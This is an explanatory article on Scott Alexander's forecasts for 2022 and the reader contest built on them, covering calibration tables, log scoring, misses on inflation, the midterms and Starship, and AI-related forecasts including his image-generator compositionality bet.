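# Scott Alexander's Predictions for 2022 and How They Were Scored

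## The January 2022 list and the contest built on it

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. On 31 January 2022 he published Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022*, a long list of possible events for the year, nearly all with probabilities. The post also invited readers to forecast the public events on it and try to beat him. Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, graduate students at Harvard and Columbia, ran the contest, and 508 people entered. A year later Alexander reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023). Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) announced a later edition on the forecasting site Metaculus, with a prize pool of $10,000.

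### A yearly exercise in calibration

Alexander has made forecasts like these every year since 2014 and graded them afterwards. Other bloggers noticed them well before there was a contest. Econlib (2017), an economics site, reproduced his graph for 2016, with a red line for perfect calibration and a blue one for his own record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2021), which carried the list for 2021, he wrote that he wanted to get better at telling how much he knew and how certain he was, and that he was not claiming expertise on the topics.

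A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one outcome is very weak evidence about whether 70% was the right probability. Alexander groups his forecasts into bins by stated probability and counts the successes in each. He uses fewer bins by restating low probabilities, so that a 10% chance of something happening becomes a 90% chance of it not happening. "Right" in his tables therefore means that the outcome he considered more likely occurred.

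This works badly at 50%, where he favours neither side. A 50% forecast that Bitcoin will end the year higher is the same as a 50% forecast that it won't, yet one will count as right and the other as wrong, so the tally depends on how he worded his questions. He reports the 50% bin anyway, though he says readers argue about this every year.

His 2021 record is the natural baseline for 2022. He published it in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions* shortly before the new list came out. The table compares it with his 2020 figures, from Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*.

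| Stated probability | Right in 2020 | Right in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 60% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| 70% | 15 of 21 (71%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| 80% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| 90% | 16 of 19 (84%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 95% and 99% | no count | 8 of 8 (100%) |

Alexander thought his 2021 results showed very slight underconfidence, except in the 60% bin, and decided not to change much in response. That seems right. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 22 predictions at 60% should expect about 13 to come true, and will fairly often miss that by two or more. Alexander's 11 is less than one standard deviation off, as are his counts in the other 2021 bins.

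That comparison assumes that forecasts succeed or fail independently of one another, but in 2020 many of them failed together. Alexander blamed most of that year's misses on expecting COVID lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and on failing to foresee a dispute with *The New York Times* and its consequences. He suggested that if most years are normal and a few are very strange, a forecaster who gets the long-run frequencies right will seem a little underconfident in the normal years and badly overconfident in the strange ones. His own results roughly fit that pattern, since he put himself at 4% underconfident for 2019 and about 10% overconfident for 2020. The argument is sound, but it could also excuse almost any bad year, and only a long run of years could test it. It matters for 2022 because that year also brought large, connected surprises, with a war in Ukraine and a surge in inflation.

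### What was on the list

Most of the 2022 list consists of 92 items that Alexander wrote himself. Ten concern US and world affairs, 11 economics and technology, 11 COVID, 17 his friends and housing community, 19 his personal life, 8 his work, 11 the blog and 5 prediction markets (markets, in real or play money, whose prices people can read as probabilities). He redacted the wording of eight private items but left their numbers visible. Another item, about arranging cover for time off, has no number. In the last item, he gives an 80% chance that he will post his scores before 1 February 2023.

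Many of the public items repeat questions from the 2021 list with new probabilities. Alexander raised his probability of a major flare-up between Russia and Ukraine from 20% to 50%, and of SpaceX's Starship rocket reaching orbit from 60% to 90%. He lowered his probability of Bitcoin rising above $100,000 from 40% to 20%. He kept the probability of the Dow Jones stock index closing above 35,000 at 90%. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten called that prediction silly, since it amounted to a 90% chance that the index would not fall 2% in the next ten months.

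Alexander did not let himself check prediction markets, which he said would spoil the fun, and he spent at most five minutes researching any one question. For 2021 he had only tried to avoid markets and specific research, and he already knew some of the market prices. The 2022 predictions are therefore quick judgements by a well-read generalist, and he could presumably have done better on some of them with more time.

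The remaining 52 items came from other people. Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, supplied 22, and the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, supplied 30. Alexander responded to these forecasts as if he were trading them, a format he borrowed from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader. He bought a forecast by raising its probability, sold it by lowering the probability, and held it by adopting the probability unchanged. He held 11 of Vox's forecasts, sold 6 and bought 3; of Yglesias's, he held 21, sold 5 and bought 3. He marked the other three as not applicable because events had already settled them or greatly changed their odds since they were written. He held, for example, Vox's 85% forecast that AI would discover a drug promising enough for clinical trials.

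He gave reasons for a few of the trades, and they vary a good deal in quality:

- Vox gave 70% to at least one country having under 10% of its people vaccinated with two shots by November. He bought this to 95%, on the grounds that there are a lot of countries and that North Korea, as far as he knew, was refusing all vaccines.
- Vox gave the film *Belfast* 55% to win Best Picture, while mentioning that betting markets had it at 30%. Alexander knew nothing about films and went with the market. His rule against looking at markets leaked here, through no fault of his own.
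- Yglesias gave 70% to consumer price inflation above 4% in the year to November. Alexander sold to 50%, while admitting that Yglesias knew more about inflation and that he was betting against him partly to make things interesting.
- Vox gave 95% to the Democrats losing both houses of Congress. He sold to 90%, arguing that 95% for both implies 97.5% for each.

The last case multiplies 97.5% by 97.5% to get about 95%, which is valid only if the two losses are independent. A reader pointed out that they aren't, since losing the House makes the party more likely to lose the Senate too. A 96% chance of losing the House and a 99% chance of losing the Senate if it loses the House also give about 95%. Readers and Alexander both ended up thinking 95% was too high, but the correlation makes his reason weaker than it looked.

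The inflation trade poses a different problem for grading Alexander, because he picked the number partly to make things interesting, so it is not quite a statement of what he believed. Holding also has a drawback, because he took over his sources' disagreements with each other. Vox gave Emmanuel Macron a 65% chance of re-election as president of France, and Yglesias gave him 60%. Alexander held both, so his list has two probabilities for one election.

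### From a personal record to a contest

Grading for calibration is useful for self-assessment, but it is a poor way to compare forecasters. Marks, who wrote the contest's rules with help from Neyman, explained why with an example from basketball. Someone could pick a team at random before every game of the season and give it a 50% chance of winning. About half of those teams would win, so the forecaster would finish the year with nearly perfect calibration, better than that of the statistical model at the analysis site FiveThirtyEight. But the forecasts would carry no information, because they wouldn't give higher chances to the teams more likely to win, as the FiveThirtyEight model does.

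Marks called the missing quality informativeness, or perhaps accuracy. People can compare themselves on it if they all forecast the same events and someone applies a scoring rule, a formula that turns each probability and its outcome into a number. He credited a precedent from the year before. Mowshowitz had given his own probabilities for Alexander's 2021 list, and SimonM, a user of the forum LessWrong, had then scored both forecasters against each other and against market prices. The markets scored best, followed by Mowshowitz and then Alexander.

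Nobody regarded that as a clean test, because Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's guesses first and could choose which ones to adjust, as Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten. Marks reasoned that if several people went over Alexander's list separately, they still could not fairly compare themselves with Alexander, but they could compare themselves with each other. He tried this with a few friends, it went well, and he asked Alexander whether he and Neyman could do it for the blog's readers.

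The organisers took the contest's 74 events from the public part of Alexander's own list and from the Vox and Yglesias items. Entries closed at noon Pacific time on 14 February 2022. Under Alexander's rules, entrants could not use prediction markets or spend more than five minutes researching each question. The prize was a free subscription to the blog and "eternal glory", which Alexander said would realistically mean a mention in an open thread.

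The entry form showed Alexander's forecast for each event, along with those of Vox and Yglesias where they existed, and Marks told entrants to feel free to use them. The organisers filled in Alexander's number for any question left blank, so someone who left the whole form blank would have tied with him. Entrants also had up to two more weeks of news than he did, while Russian troops were massing on the Ukrainian border. One reader asked for the contest to come at the top of the post next time, saying that knowing Alexander's record made it tempting to copy all his answers. The following year's rules, in Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest*, included a "Blind Mode" that barred people from looking at anyone else's entry.

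The organisers kept the entries private for at least a month after the deadline to avoid affecting prediction-market prices, and promised not to trade on them before they were public. While entries were still open, Astral Codex Ten's *Two Small Corrections And Updates* announced that the organisers planned to combine readers' forecasts and compare the aggregates with various prediction markets. A co-founder of Manifold Markets, a new play-money site, wrote in the comments that it had opened a market on each of Alexander's predictions in the contest. Alexander had given Manifold a 30% chance of still running and being active at the end of the year.

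Meanwhile, readers were arguing about resolution, the decision after the deadline on whether an event had happened. Several doubted that "Supreme Court will overturn Roe v. Wade" was clear enough. They disagreed about whether it would count if the Court narrowed the right to abortion without rejecting it.

### The log score

Marks and Neyman graded the entries with the log score. An entrant's score on each question was the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, with the minus sign dropped. Their total was the sum of these scores over all the questions. Lower totals are better, and a total of 0 would mean that the entrant had given 100% to every true outcome.

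Suppose an entrant gives an event a 90% chance. If it happens, the penalty is 0.11. If it doesn't, the penalty is 2.30, because the entrant gave only a 10% chance to what happened. An entrant who says 50% receives a penalty of 0.69 either way. The penalties are lopsided on purpose, so one miss at 90% adds as much as about 22 successes at 90%. The penalty for a miss is 4.61 at 99% and infinite at 100%.

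An example with ten basketball games shows how this score differs from calibration. The random picker, at 50% throughout, gets a penalty of 6.93. A second forecaster gives 70% to ten favourites, sees seven of them win, and gets 6.11. A third gives 90% to ten teams, sees nine win, and gets 3.25. If five of the random picker's ten teams won, all three forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet the largest penalty is about twice the smallest. An overconfident forecaster who gives 90% to ten teams, of which only seven win, gets 7.65, which is worse than the random picker.

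By the same sums, forecasters minimize their expected penalty under this rule by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.61 for saying 70%, 0.69 for saying 50%, and 0.76 for saying 90%. An entrant who cares only about finishing first has different incentives, and a few of the 508 said they had played to win.

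## How the forecasts turned out and how well calibrated they were

Alexander graded each item on his 2021 list himself. For 2022, the contest organisers, Marks and Neyman, did the public grading. They released a spreadsheet with the outcome of each question and the log scores of each entrant, the market prices and several combined forecasts. Each log score can be converted back into the probability that produced it. Alexander seems not to have published a calibration table for 2022, so the calculations below all start from the spreadsheet.

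### What was graded

The spreadsheet covers less than half of the list. Marks had announced 74 events, but the spreadsheet has rows for only 70. Of those, 67 have an outcome: 34 of Alexander's own items and 33 that he took from Vox and Yglesias. Alexander gives the number of questions as 71 in his post on the results, but his 67 scores add up to the organisers' total for him, 37.96, to within rounding. The three rows without an outcome are a duplicate question about Macron and two questions with wording problems.

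That leaves 58 of Alexander's own 92 predictions unscored. Fifty-five concern his friends, personal life, work and blog, and he does not appear to have published individual grades for them. The other three concern the Beijing Olympics taking place on schedule (99%), the price of Bored Apes, and Alexander posting his scores.

Alexander gave a 40% chance that the cheapest Bored Ape on sale, a digital collectible, would end the year below its current price, which he put at $203,000. Within days he admitted in *Open Thread 210* that the true figure was $320,000. He promised to judge his own forecast against the correct price and left Marks and Neyman to decide what to do in the contest. They apparently dropped the question, since it has no row in the spreadsheet. Alexander corrected a second mistake in the same thread. Yglesias had asked about a recession at the end of 2021, and Alexander had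 answered as if it were about the end of 2022. He called his own number "dumb" and told entrants to forecast what Yglesias had meant, but that question has no row in the spreadsheet either.

Alexander gave himself an 80% chance of posting his scores on time, and whether he did is hard to settle. The contest results came out in late January 2023, a few days before his deadline, but they covered only public questions, so the forecast came true only if he meant those and not his whole list. His similar forecast a year earlier clearly came true. He gave himself a 70% chance of posting his 2021 scores by the end of February 2022, and he posted them in January.

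### Technology and the economy

The table compares Alexander's forecasts on these topics with three others. The superforecaster column combines the forecasts of 12 entrants whom Philip Tetlock's research programme had identified as repeatedly accurate. The "all entrants" column is Neyman's aggregate of all 508 entries.

| Event | Alexander | Market | Superforecasters | All entrants | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
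| Starship reaches orbit | 90% | 94% | 86% | 85% | No |
| Dow above 35,000 | 90% | 54% | 75% | 80% | No |
| Dow above 37,500 | 40% | 30% | 43% | 49% | No |
| Inflation below 5% | 90% | 45% | 73% | 61% | No |
| Inflation below 3% (from Vox) | 80% | 29% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Unemployment below 5% | 50% | 73% | 68% | 70% | Yes |
| Bitcoin above $100,000 | 20% | 8% | 19% | 12% | No |
| Ethereum above $5,000 | 20% | 20% | 24% | 23% | No |
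| Ethereum above 0.05 Bitcoin | 90% | 36% | 87% | 84% | Yes |
| GameStop shares above $100 | 30% | 50% | 36% | 26% | No |
| Google widely allows remote work | 50% | 14% | 52% | 55% | No |

This was Alexander's worst section. His penalty on the ten items he wrote himself was 9.7, while answering 50% to all ten would have scored 6.9. The superforecasters (7.5), the aggregate (7.1) and the market (7.0) also did slightly worse than that baseline.

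Starship accounts for much of that and is the clearest case of a mistake everyone made. Alexander was less confident than the market and only a little more confident than the other two groups. Foust (2026) reported in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that the rocket first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth flight. SpaceX had deliberately kept the first thirteen flights short of orbit, and it nearly did the same with the fourteenth after one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early. One wrong forecast proves little, but Starship missed the deadline by almost four years, so it is hard to believe that 90% was the right number and Alexander was merely unlucky.

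On inflation and share prices, by contrast, Alexander's forecasts were far from the others'. He gave inflation below 5% twice the market's probability, and inflation below 3% nearly three times the market's. In his notes on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that, as far as he understood, both the Federal Reserve and the markets expected lower inflation than Yglesias did. Under his own rules, he could do little to check this.

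His inflation forecasts are also not very consistent with each other. He kept Vox's 80% forecast that inflation would average under 3%, yet gave a 50% chance that November's annual rate would be above 4%. He was 90% confident that inflation for the year would stay below 5%, but only 80% confident that the November rate would stay below 6%. The measures differ a little, which might explain some of this, but more likely he considered each question separately and, on the ones from Yglesias, stayed fairly close to Yglesias's numbers. The spreadsheet has no rows for the two November forecasts, so the contest left out his more cautious numbers and recorded the ones that did worst.

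These three misses, on the Dow at 35,000 and the two inflation questions, account for much of his result. Over all 67 questions, his penalty was 3.2 points higher than that of the entrants' aggregate, and these three produced roughly all of that gap. On the 58 questions that the market had prices for, his penalty was 8.1 points higher than the market's, and the same three contributed 4.5 of those points. The comparison with other entrants probably understates how far off he was, since they could use his numbers.

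Alexander sometimes beat the market. He was confident that one unit of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, would stay above 0.05 Bitcoin, and it did, though the market price implied only a 36% chance. That question gained him 0.9 points relative to the market. Most of the market prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders, so a few odd prices are not surprising.

Alexander had given the item about Google a 20% chance in his 2021 list on Astral Codex Ten, and he counted it as having happened. Several readers objected, two of them because Google's recruiters had told them they would have to come into an office. He then raised his forecast to 50% for 2022, and the organisers resolved the item as no.

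Eight of these items repeat ones from 2021, and with a year more experience he moved his forecasts in the right direction on five of them. He lowered his forecasts for Bitcoin, Ethereum at $5,000, GameStop and the Dow at 37,500, and raised the one for Ethereum against Bitcoin. He moved in the wrong direction on Starship and Google, and left his forecast for the Dow at 35,000 unchanged.

### Ukraine, the midterms and COVID

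Alexander gave a 50% chance of a major flare-up between Russia and Ukraine, and he lost 0.69 points when Russia invaded in February. Market prices implied 76%. The superforecasters and the entrants' aggregate, which both had a later deadline, were at 56%.

Soon after the invasion, in a post about which commentators had seen the war coming, he graded his own performance on this forecast "medium". He had put the chance of a flare-up at 50%, and he had also kept Yglesias's forecast that Russia would not invade, which implied a 40% chance that it would. He wrote that a charitable reader could take this to mean 40% for an invasion and another 10% for something smaller, but he had actually forgotten the first number by the time he wrote the second, and both had sounded about right. He concluded that he had been somewhere between 40% and 50%, close to Metaculus at 44%, and he suspected that he had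 glanced at the markets before making his list.

That grade seems fair, since he did no worse than the informed consensus at the end of January but didn't improve on it. Richard Hanania, a commentator whom Alexander praised in the same post, said 65% on 2 February, when Metaculus stood at 49%. Mowshowitz said 30% that month. Alexander also warned against concluding much about anyone from a single question, and suspected that many of the successful forecasters had a political bias that happened to match events.

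The American midterm elections in November hurt his score more. He gave 90% to the Democrats losing both houses of Congress, 80% to their losing at least two Senate seats and 60% to a net loss of at least one governorship. None of these happened, and he lost 4.8 points on them, about an eighth of his total. Most other people made the same mistakes. The entrants' aggregate forecasts were 88%, 87% and 74%, and lost 5.5 points. The market's probabilities for the two questions about Congress were much lower, at 73% and 53%, but its forecast for the governorships was further off than Alexander's.

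He did better on COVID, where seven of the 11 items he wrote went the way he thought more likely. His four misses were all at 60%. He wrongly expected the US Food and Drug Administration to approve the antidepressant fluvoxamine for COVID, a new variant to make up more than a quarter of cases, airlines still to require masks on domestic flights, and most shoppers in his local grocery store to be wearing masks on 31 December. In 2020 he had expected restrictions to end sooner than they did, but this time he overestimated how long the pandemic and the precautions against it would last. The entrants' aggregate put the new variant higher than he did, at 77%, and the masked shoppers lower, at 41%.

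### The calibration table

The table below flips forecasts under 50%, as Alexander's own tables do. The last column shows how many successes a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect.

| Stated probability | His own items | Vox and Yglesias items | All | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3.0 |
| 60% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 14 (50%) | 8.4 |
| 65%, 75% and 85% | none | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3.7 |
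| 70% | 6 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 (91%) | 7.7 |
| 80% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 9.6 |
| 90% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9.9 |
| 95% and 99% | 7 of 7 | 1 of 1 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 7.7 |

Alexander was right on 45 of 61 forecasts, excluding those at 50%, while his probabilities implied he would be right on about 47. That is very slight overconfidence, well within what chance would produce.

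The 90% row still looks bad. If each of his 90% forecasts had a 90% chance of being right and they were independent, four or more misses out of 11 would happen only about 2% of the time. But they weren't independent, because the inflation that made one forecast wrong in 2022 also led to higher interest rates, which tend to push share prices down. The war made the inflation worse. Counting the Dow and inflation as one forecast leaves three misses out of 10, and three or more would happen about 7% of the time. The 90% row is also the worst of the seven, and with that many rows, one is likely to look odd.

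The same problem affects all his confident forecasts. He made 32 at 80% or above and got six wrong, when he should have expected four. Two of the six were about Congress, and the Democrats' success in the Senate made both wrong. Two were about inflation, where missing the 5% threshold meant missing the 3% one as well. The others were about the Dow and Starship. So the six misses come from roughly three surprises: the economy, the election and Starship's delay. Linked outcomes also helped him, because a bad year for asset prices made him right about Bitcoin, GameStop, Ethereum at $5,000 and the Dow at 37,500.

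Two of the six forecasts in the 50% row are for Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva to win the same Brazilian election. One was bound to count as right and the other as wrong, whatever Alexander knew about Brazil.

Taken as he wrote them, Alexander's probabilities on his own 34 items imply that about 14 of the events would happen, but only eight did. If the events were independent, the gap would be more than two and a half standard deviations. Restating the low forecasts hides this pattern, which may matter more than the 90% row. Leaving aside the 50% forecasts, he was on the wrong side of nine of these questions. In eight of them, he had expected something that didn't happen. The exception was Manifold, which he thought would probably not still be active. The Vox and Yglesias items don't show this pattern, since his forecasts implied about 24 events and 23 happened. Some of the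 gap on his own items comes from the same linked surprises, and a pattern found only after the results were in deserves some suspicion. Still, it suggests that he tended to overestimate the chance that the events in his own questions would happen.

### What the misses cost

Alexander's four misses at 90% added 9.2 penalty points, almost a quarter of his total of 38.0. That total was still lower than the 46.4 he would have received by answering 50% to all 67 questions.

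If Alexander's probabilities had all been correct, his expected penalty would have been about 34. His actual penalty was four points higher, or about one standard deviation if the questions were independent. Most of his penalty therefore came from being unsure of the outcomes. He put 20 of the 67 questions at 50% or 60%, where even a perfectly calibrated forecaster loses about two-thirds of a point per question on average. Mowshowitz made a related point about the previous year's forecasts in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, calling calibration important but "a small part of making good predictions".

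Alexander's score would have improved slightly, from 38.0 to 36.0, if he had said 80% wherever he said 90% and 20% wherever he said 10%. Halving his probability of inflation below 5% would alone have lowered it by about as much, 1.7 points.

### Compared with 2021

Alexander was right slightly more often than his probabilities implied in 2021 and slightly less often in 2022. Neither difference is large enough to mean much. The tables also cover different kinds of questions, because the 2021 one includes his private items. He can presumably predict whether he will move house better than he can predict the Dow, and he has some control over whether he moves. Grading the full 2022 list, rather than just the public part, might have given a better result.

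The 2022 results only weakly support his theory that strange years make a forecaster look badly overconfident. The year was strange enough, but he was about three percentage points overconfident, far less than the 10% he reported for 2020.

Pooling the results from 2020 to 2022 gives larger bins. Alexander's 60% forecasts came true exactly half the time in each year, for a total of 26 out of 52, when he should have expected 31. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one time in ten. His 90% forecasts came true 33 times out of 41, against an expected 37, and a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one time in twenty. Both calculations treat the forecasts as independent, which they certainly weren't in 2020 or 2022, so results this poor are more likely than those odds suggest. The pooled results still give him some reason to treat his 60% as close to a coin flip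 and to say 90% less often, and they are better evidence for this than the 2022 table alone.

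## The one AI question and the arrival of ChatGPT

Only one of the forecasts whose wording Alexander made public mentions AI, and it came from the Vox journalists Matthews, Piper and Samuel (2022). Their article *22 things we think will happen in 2022* gave an 85% chance that AI would discover a drug promising enough for clinical trials, and Alexander kept that probability. On 30 November 2022 the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. Its release did not settle any question on the list.

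### The drug forecast

Sigal Samuel, who had made the forecast for Vox, marked it correct in December. Her main example in Vox's *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (2022) was a COVID treatment from the biotech company Insilico Medicine. Insilico had announced the molecule in May, and its chief scientific officer said the company would get it into trials as fast as possible. Samuel added that at least 23 AI-assisted treatments were then in clinical trials.

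Her example shows that a company only had to announce a molecule and say it hoped to test it, because "promising enough for clinical trials" doesn't require a trial. The 23 treatments are weaker evidence, since researchers could have discovered many of them before 2022.

It is also unclear what counts as discovery by AI. AI can help find a target in the body, design a molecule or predict how it will behave, and there is no agreed standard for how much of this makes a drug "AI-discovered", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The tracker's example is zasocitinib, which the biotech company Nimbus found using physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

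Vox's forecast was even easier to meet because it also counted an old drug for which AI had found a new use. Alexander left that part out when he copied the item to Astral Codex Ten, and the contest used his shorter version. The entrants were therefore forecasting a slightly harder event than Samuel was, though the outcome was probably the same either way because Insilico's molecule was apparently new.

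Events of this kind had already happened several times by January 2022. Samuel based her forecast on a series of them in 2020 and 2021, including a new antibiotic and a pill for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The writer Calum Chace noted that Insilico and the British startup Exscientia had both taken AI-developed drugs into human trials during 2021, and he thought they and others would very likely do so again in 2022. Hundreds of startups were also exploring machine learning for pharmaceuticals, according to an investor quoted in the North Carolina Medical Society's *MIT Technology Review Looks at What is Happening with Artificial Intelligence*.

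If anything, 85% looks too low. Alexander's reason for buying Vox's vaccination forecast also applies here, since any one of those startups could have made the forecast come true. The best reason for a lower number is that nobody could be sure how the organisers would judge such a loose question. That may be why others were more cautious. The superforecasters' combined forecast was 74%, the aggregate of all entrants was 75%, and the market price implied 71%.

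The organisers resolved the question as yes. Alexander's penalty was 0.16, against 0.29 for the aggregate, a trivial gain in a total of 38. Of the 90 or so entrants whose scores the organisers listed individually, about 40 gave exactly 85%, the same as Alexander. Blank answers defaulted to his number, so many of them may have had no opinion of their own about AI and drugs.

Four years later, drugs of this kind are still some way from routine use. AIAIAI.FYI reports that as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. pharmaphorum expects the FDA to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave its fibrosis drug to the first patient in a phase III trial, the last stage before a company normally applies for approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Bilodeau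 (2026) points out in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in phase I, but that this advantage may not last into later trials.

### A question nobody asked

The log score only penalises people for probabilities they have stated. Alexander, the other entrants and the market all gave a probability for Starship and lost points on it, but none of them gave one for anything to do with chatbots. Whether an entrant expected language models to be the technology story of the year or thought they were a fad therefore had no effect on their score, so we can't judge from the scores whether Alexander or anyone else foresaw ChatGPT.

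Four of Alexander's items on economics and technology concern cryptocurrencies or digital collectibles, and none concerns AI. This is weak evidence about what he thought was worth watching, because he carried many questions over from the year before, and a yearly list needs events with a clear yes or no by December. "Language models become important" would have been impossible to grade, and writing a gradable question about a popular chatbot from OpenAI would have required someone to think of that possibility in January.

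When people did ask forecasters about language models, the forecasts could be very wrong. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had forecasters predict the best scores AI would reach on several tests by the end of June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for secondary-school students) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |

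The MATH score was about four times what they expected. By the end of 2024, the leading models had scored above 90% on both tests, which are now too easy to show differences between the best models.

Entrants might have made the same kind of mistake on a question about language models in the 2022 list. It's hard to say more, because we can't infer from the errors on two tests what Alexander would have said about a third thing.

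### Codex and the problem of cool prototypes

Alexander wrote about the speed of AI progress in 2022, but not in a form the contest could score. In March, five weeks after entries closed, he discussed a forecasting question about when programs would write programs for us. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) describes how the community's forecast had moved between 2025 and 2028, with his own in that range. In late 2020, just before the question stopped taking forecasts, the community's forecast was January 2027. OpenAI met the criteria in mid-2021 by releasing Codex, a model that writes computer code.

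Alexander raised Codex as a counterexample to an analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, linked in the same post, which had found weak evidence that forecasters expected more progress than they got. He called Codex "quite the data point" but didn't want to change his mind much over a single case. Alternatively, he suggested, forecasters may underestimate how often a cool prototype will meet a question's criteria without being the great breakthrough that people had in mind when they wrote it. He thought something similar might have happened with a question about nuclear fusion.

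That reading fits the drug question well. Someone who reads "AI will discover a new drug" probably imagines a medicine that helps patients, but a company's announcement about a molecule it had not yet tested in people was enough to satisfy the question. A forecaster who took the wording literally would have given a probability above 85%, without needing any unusual beliefs about AI.

### The bet on image generators

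In June Alexander bet money on AI progress. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out, and it was bad at compositionality, or combining the parts of a scene as the prompt described. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander wrote that he expected a few months of research to fix such problems.

A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. He believed the failures occurred because the AI lacked any internal model of the world, and that fixing them would be about as hard as building a fully intelligent machine. He also reminded Alexander of a 2020 forecast that language models with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would exist by about then.

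They bet $100. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five prompts and have it make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. Alexander's acceptance of an even bet shows only that he thought he had a better than 50% chance of winning, so it adds very little to what we know about his calibration.

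He claimed victory within three months. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he reported trying the prompts on several newer models, with help from people who had access to them. Google's Imagen got three right by his count. Another Google model, Parti, got two, and produced a correct image for a third prompt on its eleventh try. He argued that AI had probably reached the required level before he made the bet, since Google had announced Imagen in May.

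Alexander's count was generous. Imagen refused to draw people, so he replaced the humans in the prompts with robots and accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Readers objected so loudly that Edwin Chen, of the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the images. The staff accepted only the cat in a top hat. They rejected the llama because it had no clear bell on its tail, and the farmer because its basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the full three years.

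The table shows how many of the five prompts each judge accepted for the best model at each check, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

| Images from | Model | Alexander | Surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | no count |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | no count | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | no count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | no count |

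Surge AI checked the bet a second time because the 2023 contest asked whether any AI would win it by the end of that year. Prediction market users had put the chance at 62%, and some were furious when Surge AI found that DALL-E 3 had fallen one prompt short. The contest also asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-4, the successor to the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in March.

Forecasters expected progress on the image question to come sooner than it did, unlike with Codex and the MATH scores. Alexander did too. He was right that ordinary progress would solve the five prompts, but he had written that it would take a few months, and by the stricter standard it took between a year and a half and three years. His theory about cool prototypes doesn't help much to explain this result either. Imagen was the kind of impressive early system that he thought might get past a question's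 criteria, but it failed once someone other than Alexander applied them strictly.

He finally won in June 2025. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, got all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that the bet was over. Alexander admitted that the judges had probably been right to reject the earlier models, which seemed to have got some of the scenes right by coincidence.

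Alexander also thought the bet supported a much larger conclusion, that "real understanding" is what people call pattern-matching when the patterns are deep enough. He was answering critics who had said that AI only matches patterns and would need real understanding to go further. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had good grounds for claiming to have won the bet, but not that AI had mastered compositionality.

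Marcus has a point, since five prompts chosen in 2022 are a small sample of what a person can describe. Alexander himself supplied some evidence for this when he asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, and with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. GPT-4o couldn't get everything right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to succeed once they could draw one part at a time and check their work against the prompt. He said he couldn't prove that, but offered to bet on it.

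## What the contest showed about forecasters, crowds and markets

Alexander hoped the contest would replicate earlier findings about forecasting, such as the accuracy of superforecasters and of crowds. He reported the results on Astral Codex Ten (2023) as percentiles, meaning the share of entrants each score beat.

| Forecast | Total penalty | Typical probability given to what happened | Percentile |
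|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 40.2 | 50% | 11th |
| Alexander | 34.7 | 55% | 54th |
| Median superforecaster | not given | not given | 84th |
| Simple average of all 508 entrants | 32.0 | 58% | 84th |
| The organisers' adjusted aggregate | 31.8 | 58% | 85th |
| Average of the 12 superforecasters | 29.7 | 60% | 97th |
| Market prices | 26.6 | 63% | 99.5th |
| Best single entrant | 25.7 | 64% | first place |

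The third column converts each penalty into the probability that would produce it if given to every true outcome. For Alexander, that probability is 55%. Percentiles make the gaps look bigger than they are. The average of all entrants was equivalent to 58% and the average of the superforecasters to 60%, yet 13% of entrants scored between them.

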